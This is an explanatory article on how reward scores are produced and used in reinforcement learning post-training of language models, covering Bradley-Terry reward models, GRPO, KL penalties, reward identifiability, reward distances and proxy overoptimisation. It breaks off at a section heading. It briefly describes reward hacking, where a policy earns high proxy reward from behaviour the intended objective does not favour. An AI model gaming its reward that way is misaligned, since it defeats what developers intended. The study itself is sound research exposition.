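# Reward scores in reinforcement learning post-training: what they measure, when they can be compared, and how they part from the intended objective

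## Reward signals and how training uses them

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first pretrain it on trillions of tokens of existing text. The pretrained model continues documents well but doesn't follow requests reliably, so developers next fine-tune it on requests paired with good responses. Reinforcement learning post-training usually comes after that and needs no example responses. The model writes its own responses to a set of prompts, a scorer gives each response a number, and an update to the model's weights makes high-scoring responses more likely.

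The two main families of method get the reward score from different sources. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it comes from a second network that developers have trained on people's choices between responses. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it comes from a check of correctness. The standard checks, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024), are whether a maths answer matches the known one and whether code passes its test suite.

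Researchers call the model being trained the policy, meaning a distribution over possible responses to a prompt. The reward function is whatever rule turns a prompt and a response into the number that training uses. The intended objective is what the developers want from the policy, and it may not be measurable. The reward function is called a proxy reward because it stands in for this objective.

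### One step of training

Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, reduces the update to one line. In slightly simplified notation it is

$$\Delta\theta \propto \Psi \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where x is the prompt, y the response and π the policy with weights θ. The gradient is the direction in which to move the weights so that y becomes more likely. Ψ is a single number for how good y was. If it is positive, the weights move in that direction; if it is negative, they move the opposite way; and the larger it is, the larger the move. In this formula the score affects the policy only through Ψ. RLHF and RLVR share the algorithms, as Lambert notes, and differ in where the reward comes from.

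Only responses that the policy samples get a score, so a behaviour that is never sampled cannot be rewarded. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, encountered this limit in a toy task that rewarded small open models for producing a particular film quotation and penalised length. A Qwen2 model with 7 billion parameters, which already produced the quotation about 3.5% of the time, made no progress for about 40 steps and then learned to produce it reliably. A Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters started at about 0.5% and never learned it.

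### The scorers, on two small tasks

Skywork, a developer of open reward models, demonstrated two of them in 2024 on a pair of responses to a school arithmetic problem. Jane has 12 apples, gives away 4, buys 1, and shares what she has equally with her two siblings. One response reaches the right answer, 3. The other leaves Jane out, divides 9 by 2, and rounds down to 4. For an open-ended task, suppose a user wants a note of under 80 words asking a neighbour to keep her music down after 10 pm, and the policy produces one friendly note and one rude one.

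Exact match extracts the final answer, normalises it (so that "3" and "3.0" count as the same), and returns 1 if it equals the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Clay and colleagues use this rule on a competition problem whose answer is 117. The rule gives 1 to a lucky guess and 0 to a sound derivation with a slip in the last line. The note has no reference answer, so exact match cannot score it.

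Other programs test a property of the response instead of comparing it with a stored answer. For the apples, a program can check that three shares, plus the 4 apples given away, minus the 1 bought, equal 12. For code, the program is a test suite, and developers can either give the reward only when every test passes or give a reward equal to the fraction that pass. A program can also count the words in the note and search for "10 pm". Both notes pass because neither check tests for politeness. Exact match and test suites are both verifiers, which are rules, programs or models that decide whether a response is correct.

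A learned reward model is a network that takes in a prompt and a response and returns one number. According to Lambert, developers usually make one by adding a small linear layer to a language model and using that layer's output at the last token as the score. This score has no upper or lower limit, but some related models return bounded values. An outcome reward model estimates the probability that the answer is correct, and a process reward model labels each reasoning step as wrong (-1), neutral (0) or right (1).

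An LLM judge is a language model that developers prompt to grade or compare responses. Lambert reproduces a well-known prompt that requires a short explanation followed by a verdict of A, B, or C for a tie. It includes an instruction to disregard the order and length of the responses, which suggests its designers worried that these could bias the verdict. Judges can also return numbers. NVIDIA's *Qwen3-Nemotron-32B-GenRM-Principle* (2025) takes a response and one stated principle, such as "correctness", and scores the response by the log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No". The sample code limits each log-probability to a minimum of -50, so the score lies between -50 and 50. Another NVIDIA judge grades helpfulness from 1 to 5, according to *Llama 3 3 Nemotron Super 49B GenRM*, a summary by the hosting company Featherless AI.

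A rubric breaks the judgement into criteria, often with weights, and a judge checks them one by one. For the apple problem, it might give 1 point each for reaching 8, reaching 9 and dividing by 3, and 2 points for the final answer. The response that left out Jane would then get 2 points of 5. Clay and colleagues used a similar scheme on their competition problem, where a judge awarded partial credit for any of five intermediate results. A rubric for the note could give 2 points for making the request, 1 for the hour, 1 for the length and 2 for friendliness, and the rude note would still score 4 of 6.

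| Scorer | Apples: answer 3 | Apples: answer 4 | Friendly note, rude note | Possible values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1 | 0 | not applicable | 0 or 1 |
| Program | 1 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 or 1, or a fraction of tests |
| Skywork reward model, 27B | 0.5625 | -8.5 | one number each | any number |
| Skywork reward model, 8B | 13.6875 | -9.1875 | one number each | any number |
| LLM judge, graded | 5 | 1 | 5, 2 | 1 to 5 |
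| Rubric | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.0, 0.67 | 0 to 1 |

The reward-model scores are real outputs. The judge's grades are invented for illustration, and the other entries follow from the rules above.

### How a reward model gets its numbers

The usual training data for a reward model contain no scores at all. They consist of pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a record of which one a person (or a judge) preferred. To get from choices to numbers, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that someone prefers response a to response b depends only on the difference between their scores:

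$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \sigma(r(a) - r(b)), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training then adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the loss

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

averaged over the pairs. If the chosen response leads by 2, the loss is 0.13. If it trails by 2, the loss is 2.13, so pairs in the wrong order dominate the training and pairs already far apart hardly affect it.

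The standard loss uses which response annotators preferred, but not how strongly they preferred it. Llama 2's developers tried to include preference strength by subtracting a margin inside the sigmoid, with a larger margin for pairs that annotators had rated further apart. Lambert reports that the Llama 3 team removed the term after seeing diminishing improvements.

Adding 100 to every score leaves the formula and the loss unchanged, which is one reason these scores have no fixed zero. A positive score therefore doesn't mean that an answer is acceptable. In an example from LxzGordon's *URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B*, the page of another open reward model, a wrong answer about the output range of a sigmoid unit in a neural network scores 2.33, while the right answer scores 12.44.

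### From scores to updates

Both scores are positive, so using them directly as Ψ would push the policy towards the right answer and, less strongly, towards the wrong one. Over many samples this evens out, because the policy's probabilities must sum to one and raising some lowers others. With few samples it adds a lot of noise. Developers therefore subtract a baseline, typically an average reward, from each score and use the difference, called the advantage. Lambert shows that a baseline that depends only on the prompt reduces the noise without changing the expected direction of the update.

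Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath work, takes the baseline from a group of responses to the same prompt:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

If the policy answers the apple question four times and gets it right once, exact match returns rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right response has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has -0.58. With two right answers, the advantages would be +1 for each right response and -1 for each wrong one. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the reward part of the update.

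If the three wrong responses all make the mistake of forgetting Jane, the 8B reward model scores the group 13.69 once and -9.19 three times. The advantages are again +1.73 and -0.58, and the 27B model's scores give the same result. Within a group, GRPO removes differences between scorers in zero point and unit but keeps differences in spacing. If only two of the wrong responses forget Jane and the third is a bare wrong guess, the rubric returns 1.0, 0.4, 0.4 and 0, and the advantages are +1.54, -0.14, -0.14 and -1.26. The rubric therefore pushes the policy only slightly away from the two near misses and strongly away from the guess, whereas exact match pushes it equally away from all three.

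Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to unusual responses on prompts where the policy nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds. A lone success in a group of four gets an advantage of 1.73, while a success in an evenly split group gets 1. Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that drops the division to remove this bias, though this weakens the signal from hard prompts with a single correct response, which may be the ones most worth learning from. Without the division, advantages are also in the scorer's units again, so the lone correct response has an advantage of 0.75 under exact match and about 17 under the 8B reward model, before any rescaling elsewhere in the training code.

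GRPO with a single score per response gives every token in that response the same advantage. A mistaken step in a solution that reaches the correct answer therefore gets the same advantage as the sound steps.

Many training setups also include a penalty for moving too far. Developers keep a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning, the reference policy, and measure the distance from it by the KL divergence, which is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the log of the ratio between the new and the old probability. In the form that Wang and colleagues give, the policy maximises

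$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta \, \text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

and the coefficient β sets the price of drift. Clay and colleagues describe its purpose as preventing reward hacking (high proxy reward from behaviour that the intended objective does not favour) and protecting the fluency of the model's language.

The effect of a given β depends on the size of the rewards. If training has made a response 100 times as likely as it was under the reference policy, the log-ratio is 4.6, and with β at 0.05 the deduction is 0.23. That is 23% of an exact-match reward of 1 but under 2% of a reward-model score of 13.69. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) limits this dependence by defining rewards on a range from -1 to 1. Standard GRPO limits it by applying the penalty in the loss, alongside advantages it has already standardised.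 According to Lambert, many recipes for training reasoning models omit the penalty, so a published reward curve may come from a run without one.

### Three questions about a score

Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Post-training deliberately makes the reward function a target, and discussions of what then goes wrong tend to conflate three questions that have different answers.

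A score can miss part of the intended objective. The program that checks the note for length and hour measures both perfectly but does not measure courtesy, so training on its score does not reward the policy for staying polite.

Comparing scores from different reward models would be a mistake. The 27B reward model gave a right answer 0.56, while the model from LxzGordon gave a wrong answer 2.33, yet each ranked its own pair correctly. Adding such scores together would also be a mistake, and it creates further problems when developers train on several rewards at once. Even scores from a single model often support only limited comparisons. NVIDIA describes a higher score from its judge as better fulfilment of the principle for the same prompt, but does not claim this across prompts.

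The effect of a score also depends on how training uses it. Even a perfectly accurate verifier contributes nothing to the update when all four responses in a group are right. Two reward functions that agree on which response is best can still lead training to adjust the others in quite different proportions, as the rubric and exact match do.

Evidence on these questions comes from proofs, simulations and controlled experiments. Proofs show what must happen under stated assumptions, but not how well those assumptions describe a real model. Researchers study how a proxy reward diverges from the true objective by choosing one scorer as the "gold" reward, keeping it out of the policy's training, and plotting it against the proxy as training proceeds. This gives clean curves, although the gold reward is itself only a stand-in for what people want. Experiments that change only the scorer, and hold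 the policy, prompts and algorithm fixed, can show whether the scorer causes a difference in behaviour. Experiments with several rewards can show whether one dominates another.

Testing reward models before training takes far less compute, since no policy has to be trained. But a high test result may not carry over to downstream tasks. *RewardBench 2* (Malik et al., 2025), a benchmark of this kind, reports that progress in evaluating reward models has not brought matching gains in those tasks. Records from production systems document what happened to models that people used, but they usually involve several changes made at once and lack a gold reward to check against.

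## Mathematical results on what a score means

The constant that developers can add to every Bradley-Terry score without changing the predictions can even differ from prompt to prompt. Take any function c that depends only on the prompt x, and define a new reward

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x)$$

For two responses a and b to the same prompt,

$$r'(x,a) - r'(x,b) = r(x,a) + c(x) - r(x,b) - c(x) = r(x,a) - r(x,b)$$

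so both rewards give the same chance that a person prefers a. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, states this as a proposition and concludes that the zero of such a reward is arbitrary for each prompt.

Suppose one reward model scores the right and wrong apple answers 3 and 1, and the friendly and rude notes 2 and -1. Another scores the apple answers 53 and 51 and the notes the same as before. Both models fit any collection of same-prompt comparisons equally well. But the right apple answer scores 1 point higher than the friendly note under the first model and 51 points higher under the second, and a third, equally good model could score it below the rude note. More same-prompt comparisons won't determine how the apple answers should score relative to the notes.

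The unit of the scores is less arbitrary than their zero point. Doubling every score turns a lead of 1 into a lead of 2, which raises the predicted preference from 73% to 88%, and enough repeated comparisons would show which figure is right. But this unit measures how consistently people choose, not how much better a response is. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, state assumptions that lead to the formula. Each response has a fixed utility, each annotator perceives it with a personal bias, and the differences between biases follow a logistic distribution whose fixed spread sets the unit. If nearly all annotators prefer a note without a typo, and only two thirds prefer a medical answer with the proper caveat, the fitted scores will show a larger gap for the typo than for the caveat, even if the caveat matters more.

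### Comparisons across prompts

The constants would no longer cancel if annotators also compared responses to different prompts. The chance of preferring the apple answer to the friendly note would then depend on a difference that includes c(x₁) - c(x₂), so the predictions would stay the same only if the two constants were equal. Repeating one such comparison enough times would give the two prompts' scores a common zero point. Linking all n prompts in the dataset this way would take at least n - 1 such comparisons, each repeated enough times, and would leave a single constant for the whole dataset.

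Sun and colleagues see no theoretical reason to restrict comparisons to one prompt, and they argue mainly that comparing responses across prompts would improve label quality. Annotators make most of their mistakes on pairs that are close in quality, and two samples from the same model for the same prompt are often close. Suppose that quality within a prompt follows a normal distribution with variance 1 and that annotators' accuracy follows the Bradley-Terry curve. About 67.5% of the labels are then correct. Pairing across prompts adds the variation between prompts to the variation within them, so if the prompts' average qualities also had variance 1, the total variance would be 2 and accuracy would rise to 72.5%. Their theorem extends the result to any symmetric, single-peaked distribution, provided that accuracy rises with the quality gap at a diminishing rate.

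They also tested the idea on six base models and two dialogue datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. Existing reward models, with noise added, replaced human annotators and supplied 40,000 labels for each new reward model. Each new model then scored 500 responses to each test prompt, and the highest-scoring response was selected. Models trained on cross-prompt labels selected better responses than those trained on same-prompt labels. The advantage was greatest when the same-prompt pairs consisted of the two middle-ranked responses out of ten, and smaller when they consisted of the best and the worst.

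This is decent evidence that cross-prompt labels help a reward model rank responses to one prompt. It doesn't show that the model learned the right zero point for each prompt, because best-of-500 selection never compares scores across prompts. Simulated annotators can also always give an answer, because they only compare two numbers. A person asked whether a correct sum is better than a courteous note may have no stable opinion, but the theorem assumes that accuracy depends only on the quality gap. If the simulated annotators had themselves been trained on same-prompt pairs, some of their cross-prompt judgments would reflect arbitrary offsets in their own scores.

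### Offsets in a trained network

Reward functions that differ only by an offset c(x) for each prompt fit the data equally well. Training produces one of these functions, but it does not set each offset independently, because the network uses the same weights for every prompt. The offsets are a side effect of the network's initial weights, the order of its training data and the features it shares among prompts. If the network has learned from pairs that showing the working raises the score, then responses to a prompt where nearly all of them show their working will generally score high. The loss does not constrain this offset, but the offset may still correlate with quality.

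Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, tested whether offsets do so in practice. They pooled four responses to each of 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rate helpfulness from 0 to 4, and kept the 30% that a reward model scored highest. Across six open reward models, the selected responses had average ratings between 3.20 and 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. They then subtracted from each score the same model's average score for twelve separately generated responses to that prompt. This left the ranking within every prompt unchanged but lowered the average rating of the selection for all six models, by between 0.07 and 0.33 points.

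So the offsets carried useful information, at least on data where some prompts get better responses than others. In this dataset, differences between prompts accounted for about a quarter of the variation in ratings. The offsets carry no such information when prompts don't differ in this way.

Developers can also train the offsets deliberately. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski fine-tuned small models on HelpSteer ratings, with and without a term that pulls each prompt's average score towards its average rating. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the term raised the average rating of the selected responses by 0.118 points. The version without the term ordered responses to the same prompt slightly more accurately (76.1% of pairs against 75.3%), so a developer choosing by same-prompt accuracy would have picked the version whose selected responses had the lower average rating.

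### The best policy under a KL penalty

Training on a single reward is more forgiving of offsets. Fix one prompt and let the policy be any distribution over responses. The one that maximises the KL-penalised objective is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where Z(x) is the sum over all responses that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

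$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Putting this into the objective gives, for any policy π,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The term with Z(x) doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so π* is the unique maximizer. Zhao reaches the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier.

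It is easiest to read as a statement about odds:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a \mid x)}{\pi^*(b \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b \mid x)} \cdot \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,a) - r(x,b)}{\beta}\right)$$

Only the difference in reward appears, so a prompt-dependent shift cancels, though in actual training it can still add noise unless the baseline removes it. Multiplying every reward by k does change the result, in the same way as dividing β by k.

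Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equal probability, and their rewards are 1 and 0. At β = 1, the odds become e to 1, or 73% against 27%. Multiplying the rewards by 5 makes the odds e⁵ to 1, or 99.3% against 0.7%. Setting β to 0.2 instead has the same effect.

The scorers for the apple problem differ far more than that. At β = 1, the optimal policy under exact match multiplies the odds of the right answer over the wrong one by 2.7. Under the 27B reward model, whose scores for the two answers differ by 9.06, the factor is about 8,600, and under the 8B model it is about 8.6 billion. All three scorers rank the two answers the same way. A published value of β is therefore of little use without knowing which scorer was used, or at least the spread of its scores.

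The effect of a reward also depends on the reference policy. If the reference policy gives the right answer 1% of the time, rewards of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones at β = 1 raise that to 2.7%, while rewards of 5 and 0 raise it to 60%. A response with zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero whatever its reward.

The formula describes a result that real training may not reach, because nobody can enumerate every response to a prompt and developers stop after a limited number of updates. Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, so multiplying all the rewards by 5 has no effect.

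Developers also use this formula in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They write the reward in terms of the policy, as above, and substitute it into the Bradley-Terry formula. The term β log Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so, like c(x), it cancels in the difference between the two responses' rewards.

### When the right order is not enough

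Sun and colleagues go further and claim that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly. They argue that the purpose is to find good responses, so any order-preserving transformation of the true reward should work. This holds for best-of-n selection, the procedure they use in their experiments. It would also hold for training without a KL penalty if every response had a fixed reward and the policy could learn to give the highest-reward response to every prompt.

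When outcomes are uncertain, changing the scores can alter which policy is better, even if the order of the scores stays the same. For example, a policy that always earns 0.6 has a higher average than one that earns 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.5. Squaring every score keeps 0, 0.6 and 1 in the same order, but the averages become 0.36 and 0.5, so the second policy now has the higher average.

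Code rewards present developers with a similar choice. One policy might write programs that each pass 60% of the tests, while another writes programs that pass every test half the time and none otherwise. If the reward is the fraction of tests passed, the first policy has the higher average score, 0.6 to 0.5. If the reward is 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise, the second does, 0.5 to 0. Neither reward scores a program that passes fewer tests above one that passes more, so developers can't choose between the rewards just by comparing individual programs. They have to decide which policy they prefer.

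*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026), which studies reinforcement learning from comparisons alone, gives a more extreme example. One action always receives a reward of 0. The other receives 1 with probability 0.9 and -20 with probability 0.1, for an average of -1.1. The risky action wins 90% of direct comparisons, so an update based on wins moves the policy towards it, even though its average reward is lower.

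GRPO uses numerical rewards, but in Yu's simulations it made the same mistake in all 20 runs. A group of two shows why. Standardising two different rewards always gives +1 to the higher and -1 to the lower, whatever the gap, so a loss of 20 counts no more than a gain of 1. When the group contains one of each action, the risky action gets +1 nine times in ten and -1 once in ten, for an average advantage of +0.8. Without the division by the standard deviation, its average advantage would be -0.55, and the update would make it less likely. Shifting and rescaling each group separately preserves the relative spacing of rewards within a group but changes how much each group counts relative to the others.

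### Matching the data to the use

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) treats a data source as a function f that maps the true reward function R\* to the data it would generate, given unlimited samples. A learner can at best find some reward R' with f(R') = f(R\*). The ambiguity of the data is the set of all such rewards, and the learner could end up with any of them.

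Now treat the intended use as another function g, which takes a reward to whatever the developer wants from it, such as a ranking or an optimal policy. The data are good enough for the use if

$$f(R') = f(R^*) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R') = g(R^*)$$

for every pair of reward functions, which means that any ambiguity left by the data makes no difference to the result. So it makes no sense to call a dataset ambiguous or unambiguous in general. Same-prompt comparisons leave c(x) open. Ranking responses to one prompt can tolerate that, and so can computing the KL-regularised optimum. Choosing the best 30% of a pool of responses to many prompts can't.

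Noisy comparisons can reveal more than perfect ones. If an annotator always picks the better response, the data contain only the order of the responses. If the annotator errs in the way Bradley-Terry assumes, the preference rate also gives the size of the reward gap, with 73% corresponding to a gap of 1 and 88% to a gap of 2. Skalse and colleagues accordingly list noiseless comparisons as insufficient for finding an optimal policy when outcomes are random, as in the gambler example above. The advantage of noise depends on the errors following the assumed model exactly and on each pair being compared many times. According to Sun and colleagues, each response in a typical preference dataset appears in only one comparison, so a network has to infer the probabilities from other pairs.

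The framework also gives a reason to mix types of data. Skalse and colleagues prove that when neither of two sources contains all the information in the other, combining them leaves less ambiguity than either alone. The HelpSteer experiments did something like this, since the average ratings supplied the level of scores for each prompt, which differences between responses to the same prompt don't provide.

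### Potential shaping

The prompt constant is a special case of a broader freedom that appears when rewards arrive step by step. Reinforcement learning theory describes a task as a series of states and actions. When a language model writes text, the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and an action adds the next token. A potential function Φ gives each state a number, with zero for finished responses. Potential shaping changes the reward for moving from state s to state s' by action a to

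$$R_2(s,a,s') = R_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount rate, the factor by which a reward loses value for each step of delay.

For a short response, we can set γ to 1. When we sum the shaped rewards over the steps, each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so they all cancel. This leaves the original total minus Φ(x), the potential of the prompt. Every response to the prompt therefore shifts by the same amount, as with c(x). Skalse and colleagues trace the idea to a 1999 result by Ng and others, who showed that potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal, whatever the environment.

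In the apple problem, suppose a correct final answer earns 1 and a developer also wants to reward progress. The potential is 0 at the start, 0.3 once the response reaches 8, 0.6 once it reaches 9, and 0 at the end. A correct response earns 0.3, then 0.3, then 1 - 0.6 = 0.4, which still adds up to 1. A response that reaches 9 but then leaves out Jane earns 0.3 twice and loses 0.6 at the end, for a total of 0.

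A rubric that gives partial credit does not subtract it later. If each intermediate result earned a bonus of 0.3, the totals would be 1.6 for the correct response, 0.6 for the near miss, and 0 for a bare wrong guess. This changes the objective, though the new one may be sensible. Shaping could speed up learning only by moving reward to earlier steps, and it can't do this in GRPO with one score per response, because every token in a response gets the same advantage.

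Skalse and colleagues show that if annotators compare complete trajectories with Bradley-Terry noise, the data determine the reward up to potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state (and up to rewards for events that can never happen). This leaves one constant undetermined overall, because their comparisons include pairs with different starting states. Ordinary preference data don't include such pairs, so they leave a separate constant undetermined for every prompt. If annotators can also compare fragments of trajectories, including empty ones, the single constant is determined too, because an empty fragment has a total reward of zero.

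### Distances between reward functions

Many changes to a reward function don't affect how it ranks policies, so subtracting one reward function from another is a poor way to measure how much they disagree. Multiplying a reward by a million produces a very large difference but leaves the ranking unchanged. A tiny reward and its negative are very close together, but they rank all policies in opposite orders. A useful distance has to remove the differences that don't affect the ranking before it compares two rewards.

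Gleave and colleagues proposed such a distance, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020). It has two stages. The first converts each reward into a standard form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

where the capital letters are states and actions drawn at random. If potential shaping has added γΦ(s') - Φ(s) to the reward, the extra terms in the expectation cancel it exactly, so rewards that differ only by shaping get the same standard form. The second stage computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms and converts it to a distance,

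$$d = \sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$$

which is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards and 1 for exact opposites. Correlation ignores shift and scale, so these differences disappear as well.

The paper proves that a small EPIC distance limits regret, the true reward lost by optimising the wrong reward function. The proof covers only policies that are optimal for their reward function, so it does not directly apply to language models, whose training stops well short of optimal.

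*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) generalises the recipe to a family of distances. The first step again picks one representative from each set of equivalent rewards, but it treats more rewards as equivalent because it removes redistribution among outcomes as well as potential shaping. Redistribution moves reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the action's expected reward. The next step divides each representative by its size to remove scale, and the last step measures the distance between the two results. The choice of what to remove rests on the theorem that two reward functions order all policies identically if and only if they differ by no more than potential shaping, redistribution among outcomes and a positive scale factor.

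STARC distances give both upper and lower bounds on regret, and the bounds cover every pair of policies, optimal or not. A small distance guarantees that a developer who moves to a policy with a higher proxy reward can't lose much true reward. A large distance guarantees that some such move would lose a lot of it. Any other distance with both properties must agree with STARC up to constant factors. Under the definition of regret used for STARC, EPIC provides neither bound, although the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports an upper bound for it. The two statements are compatible because they concern different sets of policies and different definitions of the loss.

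For single responses to prompts, one valid way to get the standard form is to subtract from each score the average score of some fixed policy on that prompt. Suppose the four apple responses, one right and three wrong, are weighted equally. If all three wrong responses forget Jane, exact match and the 8B reward model agree after centring and rescaling, as they did under GRPO, so their distance is 0. If one of the wrong responses is a bare guess, the rubric's scores have a correlation of 0.89 with exact match, so EPIC's formula gives a distance of about 0.24. The rubric and exact match still rank the same response highest, and the distance comes from the rubric's partial credit.

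With many prompts, STARC divides all the centred scores by one common number. GRPO divides each prompt's scores by that prompt's own spread, which is not among the transformations the theorem shows to be harmless. Centring made selection worse in the HelpSteer experiments. It can change which responses pass a filter, even though it can't change which of two policies has the higher average reward on a fixed set of prompts.

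These guarantees are hard to carry over in full to language models. The theorems assume finite sets of states and actions, which text technically satisfies, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ different responses of 100 tokens, nearly all of them gibberish. Distances that cover every possible policy also cover policies that write gibberish. A reward model that scores gibberish inaccurately could therefore be very far from the true reward by such a distance and still be safe to use with a strong KL penalty.

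Wulfe and colleagues, in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), also point out that EPIC calculates the standard form by evaluating learned rewards on transitions outside their training data, where their values are inaccurate. Their alternative, DARD, samples transitions that the environment could produce, but it has no regret bound. DARD and STARC both require knowing how the environment responds to actions, which is trivial when an action appends a token but much harder when a model is talking to a user or running commands on a computer.

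The biggest obstacle is that measuring a reward model's distance from the intended objective requires a reward function for that objective, and developers train reward models because they don't have one. The distances are more practical for comparing two proxies, or for simulated experiments with a gold reward.

### What each use needs

When developers add rewards together, the units of each reward affect which answer scores highest, but the zero points don't, because a sum of prompt-dependent constants is still a prompt-dependent constant. If they add exact match to the 8B reward model's score, a wrong answer that the reward model scores 2 points above a right one still comes out ahead, because exact match adds only 1 point for being correct. Developers can normalise each reward before adding, but that only replaces one set of weights with another.

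Using one score threshold for all prompts requires a shared zero, which preferences between responses to the same prompt don't supply. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives this as one reason it is hard to set a trusted cut-off for acceptable responses. Its method anchors the scale with the labels "good", "normal" and "bad", each tied to its own part of a fixed range of ratings. The raw offsets of ordinary reward models did help selection on HelpSteer, so filtering with them may work, but this has to be checked against outside ratings for each model and dataset.

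A policy's mean reward can change with the mix of prompts even when the policy stays the same. Under the reward model that scores the right apple answer 53 and the friendly note 2, a policy that always gives the better response has a mean reward of 12.2 on a batch with 20% apple problems and 27.5 on a batch with 50%. If two policies are compared on the same prompts, the offsets cancel in the difference between their means. For this reason, experimenters often recentre scores so that the starting policy has a mean of zero.

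| Use | What must be comparable | A separate shift for each prompt | One positive rescaling of a reward | An order-preserving transformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking responses to one prompt | Order within the prompt | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless |
| Training on one reward | Gaps, in one unit across prompts | Leaves the optimum unchanged | Equivalent to changing β | Can change the best policy |
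| Adding rewards | Gaps, in one unit across prompts and rewards | Leaves the optimum unchanged | Changes that reward's weight | Can change the best policy |
| Filtering by a threshold across prompts | Levels, with a shared zero | Changes what passes | Harmless if the threshold moves too | Harmless if the threshold moves too |
| Reporting a mean | Levels for a single mean; gaps for two policies on the same prompts | Changes the mean but not the difference | Changes the size of the difference but not its sign | Can reverse the difference |

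## Mathematical results on why optimising a proxy diverges from the goal

A reward function whose zero, unit and spacing suit its use can still score some responses too high. Training then reinforces these overrated responses along with the good ones. Mathematical results about the harm this causes differ mainly in their assumptions about the scoring errors.

### True value plus noise

In the simplest model, the proxy reward is the true value of a response, X, plus an error Z that is independent of X:

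$$\hat X = X + Z$$

If X and Z both follow normal distributions, the expected true value of a response with proxy score x̂ is

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat X = \hat x] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(\hat x - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X)+\text{Var}(Z)}$$

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves this formula and shows that it also holds approximately when the error stays within a narrow range. The fraction at the end of the formula is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in quality.

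Suppose X and Z both have variance 1, so the share is one half. The highest-scoring of 16 responses then scores about 2.50 above average, but its true value is only 1.25 above average. With 1,000 responses, the figures are 4.58 and 2.29. The gap between score and true value grows, but the true value also keeps rising because the share is always above zero. Raising the error's variance to 9 cuts the share to a tenth, so optimisation becomes less efficient but still increases the true value.

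If the errors are related to quality, with covariance C, the fraction becomes (Var(X) + C) / (Var(X) + Var(Z) + 2C). It is negative when C is below -Var(X). The proxy then underrates good responses so badly that it ranks them below poor ones on average, and optimisation does harm from the start. As long as X and Z are jointly normal, the expected true value is a straight-line function of the proxy score, so it can't rise and then fall. Gao and colleagues measured a rise followed by a fall, so they conclude that the noise breaks the model's assumptions or that something other than noise is involved. Both are plausible for a real reward model, whose errors come from features of the text, such as its length, that may also affect its quality.

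### Four mechanisms

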